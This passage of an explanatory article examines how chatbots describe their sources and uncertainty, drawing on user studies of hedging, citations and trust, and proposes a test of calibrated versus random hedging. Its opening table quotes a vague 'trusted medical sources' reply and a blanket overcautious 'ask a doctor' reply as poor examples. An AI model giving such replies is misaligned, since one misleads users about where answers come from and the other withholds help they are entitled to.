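| Misleading | "From trusted medical sources." |
| Overcautious | "I'm a language model and may be wrong. Please ask a doctor about all medical questions." |
| Better | "I searched for your tablets and this painkiller and used these two pages. Both cover taking them together. I'm not sure about the three-day limit I gave you, because neither page mentions it. Please check that with your pharmacist before you take any." |

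This reply has the most evidence behind it. Adding links, mostly to accurate pages, made people accept more of Theta's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, which is what a good self-description should do. The reply expresses doubt in the first person because that wording had the clearer effect in Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment.

Singling out one claim is less certain to help. In the closest evidence available, highlighting a model's least certain words seems to have made people warier of good advice as well as bad. Sending her to a pharmacist about one specific point is a judgement based on the stakes, and no experiment has compared it with general advice to ask a doctor.

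If the chatbot had not searched, a better reply would be, "I didn't look this up. I wrote it from what I learned in training, and I can't trace it to a particular document." People who believe that chatbots look up their answers would then learn that this answer was not looked up. It is also unknown whether they would check more as a result.

### Could candour raise trust too far?

A candid chatbot may seem so trustworthy that people stop checking it. A salesman who admits that one product is poor sounds more believable when he praises the next. Similarly, when a chatbot says it is unsure about one claim, people may assume the rest of its reply has been checked.

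Several findings make this plausible. The oldest pupils in Ozturk and colleagues' workshops treated a chatbot's openness about its limits as a reason to trust it. One AI user whom Warren and colleagues interviewed assumed that a high confidence rating meant the chatbot had already done the checking. People who looked for a chatbot's faults trusted it more afterwards.

Knowing about AI's limits doesn't necessarily make people rely on it less, either. A student told Pal and colleagues, "I know AI hallucinates and makes mistakes", but said she could check it in private, without anyone judging her, and so used it more than she probably should. In the Harborview experiment, people who considered themselves more familiar with AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice. Yazan and colleagues suggest that such people may overrate their ability to judge what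 it tells them. Familiarity was self-reported, so the result may reflect confidence more than knowledge. A self-description that leaves users feeling well informed could have a similar effect.

How much harm this does depends on how well the chatbot's hedges match its errors. Suppose a user checks the 20 answers that a chatbot hedges and accepts the other 80. If the chatbot hedges with some skill, as in the earlier example, she accepts three wrong answers. If it hedges at random, she accepts eight, but she may feel just as safe because it sounds equally frank.

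Before adopting a candid style, developers could test whether people respond to a chatbot's frank manner or to how reliable its answers are. They would compare two versions of a model that use the same wording, one that hedges the answers it is likely to get wrong and one that hedges at random. People would use each version long enough to discover some of the errors. If they still accept unhedged answers equally often from both, they are responding to the frank manner rather than to the reliability of those answers.
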